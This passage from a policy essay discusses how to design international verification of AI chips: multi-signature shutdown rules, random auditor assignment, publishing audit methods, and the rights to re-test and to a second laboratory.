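When five of the seven signatures are required, the alliance makes abuse about 20 times as likely. A great power with enough client states can therefore defeat the rule's purpose without breaking it. Requiring all seven signatures almost removes this danger, but it also lets a violator that holds a key veto its own punishment.

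The rule also has to cover shutdown by omission, because a few holders could stop the chips by refusing to sign an update they need to keep running. A party that knows of a backdoor in the processor doesn't need any signatures. States that want the device only for verification can avoid most of this risk by designing it without the ability to disable chips.

Random assignment of auditors prevents a manufacturer from picking a friendly laboratory and a government from sending its best spies to the site it most wants to see. Whoever decides which laboratories are eligible can still bias the draw. If four of six eligible laboratories belong to one bloc, a draw of two has a 40% chance of choosing both from that bloc. Drawing one from each bloc prevents this, if each bloc has a competent laboratory. The inspected state can also interfere by excluding particular people, as Iraq did in November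 1997 when it expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors. A fair rule might let a state reject a few named individuals, but not everyone of one nationality.

Published methods let others repeat an audit and judge how thorough it was, but how much this helps a technically weak state depends on the kind of finding. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on the July attacks, contrasts two findings. The attack on HAWK takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES result is harder to check, because an expert has to review the theorem even if the proof is machine-checked.

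Whoever holds scarce equipment can publish its full audit method and still keep its advantage, because a method for imaging a leading-edge chip is of little use without the microscope, the chip's layout and skilled staff. Publication also lets an attacker study the method and place a Trojan where the method would miss it. Auditors can therefore publish the main procedure but keep secret which chips, cells and properties they will check on a given day, as long as they reveal those choices afterwards.

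A right to re-test lets a state challenge both a false accusation and a false assurance. If China's regulator and NVIDIA had each been required to submit the H20, with its firmware and design files, to a laboratory chosen by a third country, that country could at least have had their statements investigated. The manufacturer can block a re-test by withholding files or samples, and its government can do so by forbidding their export. A government can also threaten the laboratory, as China's listing of TechInsights suggests, or withdraw the laboratory's approval, as the American rule on the H200 allows.

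The right to a second opinion is worth little if only one laboratory can do the work, because that laboratory's government then controls both opinions. This is likely for the newest chips. For a guarantee processor made at 28 nm, however, several mid-sized states could pay for a second laboratory in a country that none of the chip powers controls, and give it enough routine work to keep its staff in practice. They would have to do this before a dispute began, because training the examiners would take years.
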